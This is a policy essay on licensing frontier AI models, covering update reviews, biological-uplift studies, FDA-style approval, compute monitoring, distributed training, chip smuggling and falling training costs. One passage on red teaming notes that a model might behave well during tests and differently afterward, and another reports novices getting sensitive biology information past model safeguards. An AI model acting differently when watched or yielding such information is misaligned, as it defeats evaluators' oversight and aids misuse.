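### When an update needs a new license

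Developers update their models to fix bugs and keep up with changes in the world, but an update can also change a model's behavior or make it easier to attack. Guha and colleagues asked how large an update must be before the developer has to apply for a license again. Requiring approval for every change would delay safety fixes, but if no change needs approval, the license soon covers a product that the agency has never examined.

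The question is urgent because developers now release models so often. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, each with its own safety assessment. It also loosened the biology filters on Fable, which changed what users could get from a model already on release. Outside testers may also see a different version from the one the public gets. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release.

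One way around the problem is to examine only what has changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, a report on the model's tests, compares the new model with Mythos 5.1. It reports only modest differences on biological risk and notes that Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below a higher danger threshold. An agency could likewise fully review the first model in a series and give its successors shorter reviews. It would have to compare each successor with the last model it had fully reviewed, because small changes can add up to a large one.

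### The biological weapons example

The Stanford group chose biological weapons to show how a licensing law could miss its target. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) described a classroom exercise at MIT. Three groups of three or four people with no relevant training in the life sciences spent an hour asking chatbots, including GPT-4, how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses, including those that cause smallpox and the 1918 influenza, outlined how scientists make viruses in a laboratory, and gave advice about obtaining materials.

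News of the exercise spread widely, and Guha and colleagues thought that reports like it had encouraged proposals to restrict, register or license language models. But the exercise was weak evidence. Soice and colleagues called it "a qualitative classroom exercise". It had no comparison group using only a search engine, nobody attempted any laboratory work, and the students had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics. The researchers also wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, and that none of the four viruses was especially likely to start one.

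In an appendix to their article, Guha and colleagues compared the chatbots' answers with passages from Wikipedia. Wikipedia covered all four viruses, the danger that someone could make a lethal virus from synthetic DNA, and the uneven controls on the export of biological agents. They concluded that a reader could get much the same pointers from an afternoon with an encyclopedia. Chatbots also make things up, so a convincing answer might be wrong.

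The appendix is convincing about the names of the viruses but less so about the rest. The Wikipedia passages on synthetic DNA describe a worry among experts, while the chatbots answered the students' follow-up questions. A table of quotations cannot show whether a beginner would get further with a chatbot that answers questions than with Wikipedia.

The Stanford group wanted to know the marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what people can already do with tools such as a search engine. If the marginal risk is small, licensing language models would do little to prevent biological attacks, however strictly the government enforced it. The group called this problem regulatory mismatch, meaning that the law controls something other than what causes the harm.

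They thought it was better to control laboratories and suppliers than models, since an attacker needs equipment and raw materials as well as information. Laboratories able to make pathogens and suppliers of the materials would be easier to control, they reasoned, if open models multiplied faster than either in the next few years. They also cited testimony to Congress that no regulation tracked biological containment laboratories that lacked federal funding.

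Soice and colleagues agreed with part of this. They wanted every company that makes DNA to screen its orders, and outside experts to test any model larger than GPT-3 before its public release. Screening has the advantage of also working against an attacker who learned from a textbook or an unlicensed model. But it works only if governments require it, and Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, wrote that the United States still had gaps in DNA screening and in its rules for risky research in September 2026. Gounder was writing about five cases of worrying biological research that Anthropic had found and blocked on Claude. The cases involved working scientists, for whom lack of skill is much less of an obstacle.

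### What controlled studies found

To measure marginal risk, researchers give the same task to two groups, one with only internet access and one that can also use AI models. Two such studies appeared in February 2026. Both used models from around mid-2025, but their results were very different.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Novices had up to 13 hours for some problems. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87. Four of the sets also had scores from experts, who worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The novices with AI beat the experts on three of those four. The models often did better alone than with a novice. About 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty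 getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters off. The tasks together modeled the process of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

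With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a sizable effect in either direction. The success rate with AI could have been anywhere from a quarter of the rate without it to more than two and a half times that rate. Other results suggested that AI helped modestly. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though no effect was still plausible. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

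Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They found that in one task, many of the participants with AI had failed before the hands-on stage, at a step they could do on a computer, where the models often gave bad advice. Many people had taken the result to mean that hands-on skill, which text cannot teach, would keep novices from doing harm. The original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as choosing the right materials for this task, and only 12 of them then succeeded in the laboratory. But just 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could work, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41 percent, instead of 21 percent.

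They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial might find that models help more than the old one did. Nobody knows, though, how many of the people who chose wrongly would have gone on to fail in the laboratory. Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, had already warned against relying on inexperience. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

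The two studies of February 2026 show that a licensing agency's decision could depend on which test it chose. An agency that relied on computer tasks would have judged the models of mid-2025 a serious danger, while one that relied on the laboratory trial might have approved them. The laboratory trial is closer to the real harm, but it is slow. It ended in August 2025, its results were published six months later, and the explanation for them did not come until November 2026. By then the developers had replaced the models with much better ones.

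### Developers' own tests and thresholds

Companies have run smaller trials before releasing their models. In one, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed no comparable trial for six other developers, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI. OpenAI had published an earlier study comparing its model with the internet as a source of information. Narayanan and Kapoor welcomed that comparison but objected that information is only the first step, and that the study did not examine whether AI helps an attacker get a laboratory and materials.

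Zhang and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4 gave notable help in Anthropic's trials, which was one reason the company put it under stricter safeguards in 2025. The company now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, a model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

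Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had passed CB-1 and, "with some uncertainty", that it had not passed CB-2. It had called the same decision about the earlier Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Although these are a developer's judgments rather than laboratory results, they count against the claim that language models merely repeat what is in the library. That suspicion was reasonable in 2023 but is hard to maintain about the models of 2026.

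The company's test results are consistent with this. In Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview, participants wrote a virology protocol. Those using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the test report.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a test in which Anthropic gave people 16 hours to work with Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific problems. In one scenario, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept overestimating how original its ideas were.

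Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 but complained that Anthropic had never said what score would have changed its mind. A company can run its own policy without setting a score in advance, by collecting evidence and then making a judgment. But an agency that refuses a license has to give a reason that will stand up in court, and "some uncertainty" about an undefined threshold is a poor one. Anthropic also changes its thresholds. According to its *Risk Report* (2026), the company revised its threshold for new weapons in August, shortly before applying it to Mythos 5.1.

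Testing for CB-2 also depends heavily on expert labor. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted the company's dependence on labor-intensive evaluations and knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, examined how far the measurements in such tests are from an estimate of real-world risk. An agency would have to close that gap before it could defend a pass mark.

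### The FDA as a preview

The United States already licenses some AI. The FDA approved its first medical device using AI in 1995 and had approved 950 by August 2024. Annual approvals rose from 64 in 2018 to 221 in 2023. Guha and colleagues called the agency a "bellwether" for AI licensing because it has faced the same questions about testing and updates with a much easier kind of product. A program that looks for tumors in scans has one task, and doctors can check its answers against what they later find in the patient.

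Even these narrow systems are hard to regulate for the FDA, which is used to scanners and pacemakers. A program can become less accurate over time or when a hospital uses it on a different group of patients, so it may need regular changes. The FDA addresses this with a "predetermined change control plan", in which the company describes the updates it expects to make and the agency approves them together with the device. The version that Guha and colleagues describe would cover limited updates over time but not a move to a new setting or patient population.

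This is a sensible answer to the update problem when a developer knows in advance what will change, as with routine corrections to a foundation model. It would help little with the changes that matter most to a licensing agency, which are new abilities the developer did not expect.

Review times are another difficulty. The FDA's median time for reviewing a drug application was 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 it had fallen to 10.1 months for standard applications, but researchers found that the agency may have saved time by accepting weaker evidence. At the 2018 pace, an application for Mythos 5.1 filed on its release date would get an answer in July 2027, but its successor came out ten weeks after that release. An agency licensing AI models might well work faster than the FDA, since it would not have to read years of clinical trials, but it would have to be several times faster to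 keep up with new releases.

Guha and colleagues also doubted that a new agency could find the staff it needed, since the government already struggled to hire and keep technical workers. At least eight federal agencies already had some authority over AI. A single licensing office would either duplicate their expertise or do without it, and it might draw specialists away from them. Applications were likely to increase as training got cheaper, and renewals would add to the workload.

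### Where approval regulation fits

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell took up the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The regulator's power to refuse makes the testing better. A drug company tests more than it otherwise would because the agency is harder to satisfy than the company's own managers. The company also has a reason to behave well over many years, since most of its future profit depends on new drugs that the agency has yet to approve.

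They then set out the conditions that let this work for drugs and asked whether frontier AI met them.

| Condition | New drugs | Frontier models in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The agency can define the product | A particular molecule | A model that other people can alter or build into larger systems |
| It knows which firms to regulate | Firms come forward for patents and approval | Original developers are well known; firms that adapt their models are less so |
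| Tests can measure the risk | Known side effects, counted in large samples | Some dangers that nobody has yet seen or imagined |
| It can see the tests | Firms register drugs before trials in people | Developers mostly decide what to share |
| It can see development | Selling an unapproved drug widely is difficult | Cloud companies may notice large training runs; small ones are easier to hide |

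Carpenter and Ezell considered measuring risk one of the two greatest obstacles. Drug regulators know that many medicines can damage the liver, and they know how to detect the damage and estimate its probability from thousands of patients. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. Red teaming resembles the stress tests that regulators run on banks and shares their weakness, which is that testers look only for the failures they can imagine. Before the 2008 financial crisis, stress tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices. An AI model might also learn to behave well during tests and differently afterward, a problem that banks and drugs do not have.

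The other great obstacle was enforcing the tests and the limits on development. Government agencies in the United States employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and regulators receive hundreds of figures from each bank every quarter. No similar workforce or reporting system existed for AI developers. Even the FDA does not always get the studies it asks for. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study them further.

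Someone can also steal an unreleased AI model and run it, whereas a drug that fails its trials does no harm sitting on a shelf. Carpenter and Ezell, like Anderljung and colleagues, therefore asked whether developers should need approval to build a model as well as to release it.

Some features of the AI industry did suit approval regulation. Training a frontier model was becoming more expensive, which might leave a few large firms that an agency could watch, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already set up internal teams to document severe risks. Carpenter and Ezell therefore did not rule out approval regulation. The FDA also began with much less power than it has now. A 1906 law let the government remove bad drugs from sale, but review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. The science of clinical trials developed alongside these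 laws. Registration and incident reports could give AI regulators similar experience.

This is a better guide than a simple yes or no, but it assumes there is time to learn. Drug law advanced partly through disasters, each limited in size. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledged that a gradual approach works badly if the first serious accident is hard to recover from.

### Who can run the tests now

Governments have begun to build the expertise that was missing in 2023. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute that year, now called the AI Security Institute, and the United States, Japan and Canada followed. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. It has tested many leading models, including Mythos 5.2, but it relies on agreements with developers and cannot forbid a release. The European Commission's AI Office, which had about 125 staff in 2025, has stronger legal powers. Under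 the AI Act, it can demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine the developer. Governments in China and the United States now also test some models before release. All these organizations are still far smaller than the corps of bank examiners.

Outside groups still do much of the specialized testing, on terms agreed with the developers. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days to assess how well it could do AI research. METR ran a few of its own tests but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

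METR was also cautious about Mythos 5.2. It considered the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with answers that a computer can check. METR thought the model was unlikely to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this.

Models are also getting harder to test as they improve, which METR reported in November 2026 for the abilities that matter to AI research. A test that compares a model with skilled people loses much of its value once the model matches them, and the testers then have to pay experts to work through harder tasks. Work that a computer cannot check is slower and more expensive to score.

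In 2023 critics said that tests for dangerous abilities were immature. The tests have improved a great deal since then, but the models have improved faster, so an agency would still have trouble setting a pass mark that lasted. Its advantage over METR would be the legal power to demand access. For a broader picture, METR recommends a later assessment of research at Anthropic over its ten-day and pre-release reviews, because it had much more of the company's internal information for the later assessment.

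## Catching developers who train without a license

A licensing agency can test only the models that developers bring to it. A criminal group that wants a model for cyberattacks will not apply, and neither will a company that expects a refusal. The government therefore has to find people who train models without permission. The critics thought this would require monitoring far more of the world's computing than the license covered.

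### From a license to surveillance

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that unlicensed developers would be hard to catch. A government could require data centers to report any customer who uses more than a set amount of computing power, and could then investigate those customers. But training a model of a given ability takes less computing power every year, so the government would have to keep lowering the threshold and monitoring more customers. Other countries would have to do the same, or developers could rent chips abroad. Falcon, one of the best open models of mid-2023, was trained on 384 chips over two months, which would not stand out among the customers of a large data center.

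The United States began to build such a reporting system in October 2023, when an executive order from President Biden told the Commerce Department to collect reports from owners of very large computing clusters and from American cloud companies whose foreign customers trained large models. The threshold for clusters was 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, which takes roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. The department proposed detailed rules in 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order.

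A developer can also try to stay below a reporting threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes "compute structuring", in which someone splits a training run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees enough to report, much as money launderers split up bank deposits. To catch this, an agency would need reports on smaller customers too, an expansion that Kapoor and Narayanan predicted. It would also need cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, which Guha and colleagues noted could become harder as models need less compute.

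Howard described three ways around controls on who has powerful models. Someone can copy or steal a finished model, which is only a file of numbers, and he expected thieves to use bribery, blackmail and deception. A large company or a government can build its own for about $100 million, his estimate of the cost of GPT-4. Volunteers can also train a model together over the internet, and Howard pointed to Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their computers to protein research. Gamers own the same kind of chips that AI developers use, and he wrote that the world had more computing capacity for games than for AI. He concluded that only bombing data centers and "global surveillance of all computers" could produce the compliance that Anderljung and colleagues wanted.

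At most one of the three routes supports this conclusion. A company that openly spends $100 million on a model can apply for a license, so buying a model this way undermines non-proliferation more than it undermines licensing. The risk of theft is a reason to require good security from license holders. The volunteer route would force a government to watch ordinary computers, but only if they can train a model worth worrying about.

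Howard supported his conclusion by quoting Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, who had written that enforcing rules through hardware would mean policing people's use of their personal computers. But Shavit was discussing the misuse of finished models, and rejected such policing as unethical. Shavit's own proposal applied to large training runs, not personal computers.

A government's chance of catching an unlicensed developer depends heavily on where the developer is. A firm inside the country needs chips, electricity and a building there. The government may be unable to enforce its law against a foreign firm, even if everyone knows what the firm is doing. Once a finished model has spread, officials may have no training run left to find.

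### Finding a developer inside the country

The largest training runs take place in enormous data centers. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, xAI built a 350-megawatt data center in Memphis, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, drew 240 megawatts, with plans to expand both past 1,000. At that size they would rival the world's biggest aluminum smelters. Few companies make the chips these data centers use. Advocates of governing AI through compute therefore argue that officials can watch a small number of sites and suppliers and leave everyone else alone.

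Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described how such monitoring might work. Software built into each AI chip would save a snapshot of the model's weights at random moments and store a short digital fingerprint of it. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and check that the recorded training run would have produced those weights. The record would then show how much compute and what data the run used. Governments would also track every chip from the factory so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

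Inspectors would not need to visit every chip. Suppose that a share *q* of all chips holds evidence of an illegal run. The chance that *n* random checks all miss it is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so for a probability *p* of catching the developer, inspectors need

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Shavit's example assumes 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP that took a month would occupy about 1,300 of them. If each chip saved a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 percent of the 1,300 would hold at least one, so *q*, the share of all chips that hold a snapshot from the run, would be about 0.00012. For a 90 percent chance of detection, inspectors would have to check about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. Shavit assumed that one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, so this would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic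 Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

That system would need a much smaller bureaucracy than the critics imagined, but it depends on technology that did not exist in 2023. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to locate them. Scientists use the same chips for work such as climate modeling. Shavit knew of no simple way to tell that work from AI training, so some chips would have to be exempt. Inspectors would also need a way to verify a training record without repeating the whole run or seeing the company's secrets. Shavit presented the paper as a design with open problems.

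Other evidence of training can be found without special chips. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examined whether electricity use would reveal a hidden developer in the United States. Training a model with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in two years would take about 20,000 H100s. That is well under the threshold for clusters in Biden's order, but the chips would continuously draw 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 homes. Satellites can readily spot a facility that size, and only about fifty American industrial sites, such as refineries and steel mills, use enough power to hide it.

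A more careful developer would split the run among many small sites. The smallest that Parshall considered has 16 H100s and draws about 26 kilowatts, roughly twenty times as much as an average home. On its own meter, such a site would be easy to notice because it would not use much less power at night, as most businesses do. But it could share the meter of a larger business, and roughly 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide it. Inspectors would have to visit some of them at random. Parshall calculated how many visits a year would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one hidden site within two years.

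| Training run | Hidden 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year | Inspections a year if small sites hide in much larger businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

For comparison, the federal workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. The estimates assume that an inspector always recognizes a hidden site, that the developer takes its power from the grid, and that officials can trust the grid's data. In British Columbia, the power company did a similar search for illegal cannabis farms by comparing the electricity entering parts of its network with the total on customers' meters. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 such farms at the peak, each using roughly as much power as a 16-chip site. The company cut electricity theft by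 more than 80 percent.

A firm inside the United States would find it very hard to hide a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the threshold that licensing's supporters had suggested. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is much harder to find because it needs so few sites. The EU already sets its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and Anthropic recommends the same figure for large developers. If a license threshold were that low, officials might have to enter tens of thousands of businesses a year without any particular reason to suspect them, which is close to the surveillance that Kapoor and Narayanan warned about.

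Hiding a training run is also risky for an established company. Technicians, electricians and hosts would know about the equipment, and Parshall expects each 16-chip site to need a repair visit about once a year. A firm with customers and investors has much more to lose than a criminal group, which is probably why the critics wrote mainly about malicious actors.

### Training over the internet

Howard's volunteers would have much slower connections than a data center. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange updates after every step, over very fast connections. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 in the ordinary way would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

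Researchers have found ways around much of this. Each site can train its own copy of the model for many steps, then send the others a compressed summary of what changed. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two uses of these methods. A large company can link its data centers across long distances, which leaves a regulator with a known owner and several large buildings to watch. A community can also train a model over the internet with no central point of control, which is the possibility Howard had in mind.

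Covenant-72B was the largest community training run when it was announced in March 2026. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during training, while software scored each participant's contribution and rejected bad ones. Participants trained for 30 steps at a time and then exchanged updates compressed to less than a hundredth of their normal size. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 6 × (7.2 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup>), or about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. That is about half the compute of Llama 2 and less than a two-hundredth of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. On standard tests, the model did about as well as the largest Llama 2 model, which Meta released in 2023.

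The organizers expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are used in data centers rather than home computers. Eight of these chips do the work of about 18 H100s, so each participant was running slightly more computing power than the smallest hidden site in Parshall's study. The run also had a company behind it, Covenant AI, so a regulator would have known whom to contact.

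Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within Epoch AI's range for internet runs. The gap was closing, because internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year and frontier runs about 5-fold. At those rates they would meet in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted that volunteers could gather enough chips to keep up that pace and did not expect internet runs to reach the frontier this decade. Compressing the updates sent between sites also reduces performance somewhat, and the loss grows with the number of sites.

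Howard's example still has some force. Epoch AI calculated that Folding@home, at its peak, could have completed about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days. That is about the amount used to train GPT-4. A network that large has never trained a language model, and Folding@home's volunteers were helping medical research, which is easier to recruit for than an illegal model. But an enforcement system that monitors only large data centers will miss models below some size, and that size is rising.

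The record up to 2026 therefore goes against Howard's claim that compute limits were already impossible to enforce in 2023. Officials could have tracked frontier training without monitoring personal computers. The claim may become more accurate, however. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that within a decade, governments could lose the ability to detect frontier runs if distributed training keeps improving.

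### Foreign developers and smuggled chips

*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, restates the critics' case with an emphasis on other countries. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and radioactive material, but Koonin argues that AI training has no comparable footprint, and that training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks the same from outside as forecasting the weather. This is fair for a model of that size but much less so for a data center that uses as much power as a smelter. Koonin's stronger point is that domestic oversight can make companies inside a country more transparent and accountable but cannot constrain development anywhere else.

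Guha and colleagues at Stanford compared AI licensing with export controls. Governments found it so hard to stop software at the border that they restricted the hardware it runs on instead, and companies then altered their products to escape the controls. They expected developers to evade AI licensing in similar ways. Americans would still want capable models, and developers overseas would have a reason to supply them without a license.

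The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so the comparison can now be checked against evidence. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers all smuggling through 2025. Its median estimate is computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips, about a third of all the AI compute in China, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

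Both organizations had to estimate how much smuggling went undetected. The low end of Epoch AI's range is more certain, because indictments and investigative reports alone point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

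On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was his first such acknowledgment, according to NPR (2026, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). Senators also questioned him about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

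By Parshall's figures, 20,000 H100s are enough to train a model with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in two years. Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of smuggled chips is 33 times that. These chips are presumably spread among many buyers, but a small fraction of them would be enough to train a very large model. Lawmakers also worry that Chinese companies use restricted chips remotely, in data centers outside China. This requires no smuggling, and customer checks by the data center may be the only way to detect it.

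The smuggling is good evidence for the critics' case about foreign developers, but weaker evidence about whether a firm could hide inside the United States. The chips disappeared into countries where American inspectors have no authority, and the register Shavit had proposed, showing who held each chip, did not exist. Export controls can also do some good even when some chips get through, since a buyer who has to smuggle them may get fewer and pay more.

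A licensing system that depends on keeping chips from unlicensed foreign developers is vulnerable to policy changes as well as smuggling, because it works only while successive governments choose to restrict sales. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a more powerful relative of the H100. A rule issued the next month let officials approve sales case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that this could allow exports of up to one million chips, more than Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled through 2025.

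Even a perfect ban on chip exports would not give an American agency power over a developer in Beijing that uses Chinese chips. The agency could try to stop American companies from selling access to an unlicensed foreign model, but it could not make the developer apply for a license before training. The developer's own country would have to pass and be willing to enforce a similar law.

### Recalling a model after release

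A developer who has published a model's weights cannot get them back. Shavit acknowledged that people can copy weights undetectably and run them on consumer chips, but did not try to solve this problem in the proposal. Chip inspections and electricity records would not reveal who has a copy, since running a model takes far less equipment than training it. A government would have to search personal computers to find every copy, so Howard's warning about surveillance is most convincing here.

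A deployment license can still work for a domestic developer that has not yet published anything. But if a foreign developer has already put a comparable model online, the license does nothing about that model, and refusing the domestic developer a license prevents much less harm.

The United States briefly tried to license exports of model weights. On 15 January 2025, in the last week of Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework mostly dealt with chip exports, but it also required a license to send the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to many foreign destinations. A company could still train such a model and offer it to customers within the United States without permission.

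The rule had wide exemptions. Published weights needed no license, and neither did a closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, so every advance in open models would have narrowed the rule. Companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could also receive weights without a license in most places. The department had decided that, for the time being, the benefits of open-weight models outweighed the risks. The rule therefore aimed to keep unpublished weights secret, and a developer could avoid it entirely by publishing them.

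Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and told officials not to enforce it. The Commerce Department objected that the framework would stifle American innovation, burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These objections were mostly to the framework as a whole, especially its limits on chips, and not to whether officials could control model weights. The government dropped the rule before anyone could test whether officials could detect an unlicensed transfer.

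## How long a license requirement lasts as training gets cheaper

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that licensing would gain "a few years" at most, until training became cheap enough for more people than a government can police. This is the easiest of the critics' claims to check with numbers.

### The figures from 2023

One of their two pieces of evidence was Falcon, a model they estimated cost less than $1 million to train. Training used 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days, or 552,960 chip-hours. Amazon rented out A100s for $1.44 to $4.10 an hour each, so the run would have cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. The estimate holds only if each chip cost less than about $1.81 an hour. That price is plausible because large customers usually pay less than the standard hourly rate, but the estimate leaves out salaries, data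 and failed attempts.

Falcon was also much weaker than the models that licensing's supporters had in mind. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens, so the usual formula puts its training compute at 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, roughly a ninetieth of the estimate for GPT-4. We therefore can't infer from Falcon's price, about a million dollars in 2023, how soon a model like GPT-4 would cost that little.

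As evidence of how fast costs fall, Kapoor and Narayanan also wrote that training an image classifier to the same performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. A 44-fold fall over 84 months is about five and a half halvings, or one every 15.4 months.

The 44-fold fall was in compute, not dollars, as *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) makes clear. Compute was also getting cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years, or about 11-fold over seven years. Together the two trends would have made training about 500 times cheaper, halving the cost about every nine months, so Kapoor and Narayanan's case was stronger than they made it.

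### From a halving time to a number of years

Suppose that a model costs *C* dollars to train today, that a small company or a criminal group can spend *B* dollars, and that the cost halves every *h* months. The group can afford the model after *t* months:

t = h × log<sub>2</sub>(C / B)

GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. For a group with $1 million, the cost has to fall 100-fold, which takes about 6.6 halvings (the base-2 logarithm of 100). If the cost halves every 15.4 months, the rate found for image recognition, the group would wait 8.5 years. If it halves every 8 months, a widely used estimate for language models, the group would wait 4.4 years, and only this shorter wait fits the phrase "a few years."

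The halving time of training costs matters more than the group's budget or the model's original cost. A group with $10 million instead of $1 million would wait half as long. A model that cost $1 billion would be ten times as expensive as GPT-4, but if training costs halve every 8 months, this would add only 2.2 years to the wait. A license requirement therefore does not last much longer just because frontier models have become more expensive.

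### How fast language models get cheaper

The 8-month figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who collected results for more than 200 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted an equation in which a model predicts text better with more parameters and training data, and in which methods improve each year, so the same parameters and data produce better predictions. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The study covers only the main stage of training, so it leaves out reinforcement learning.

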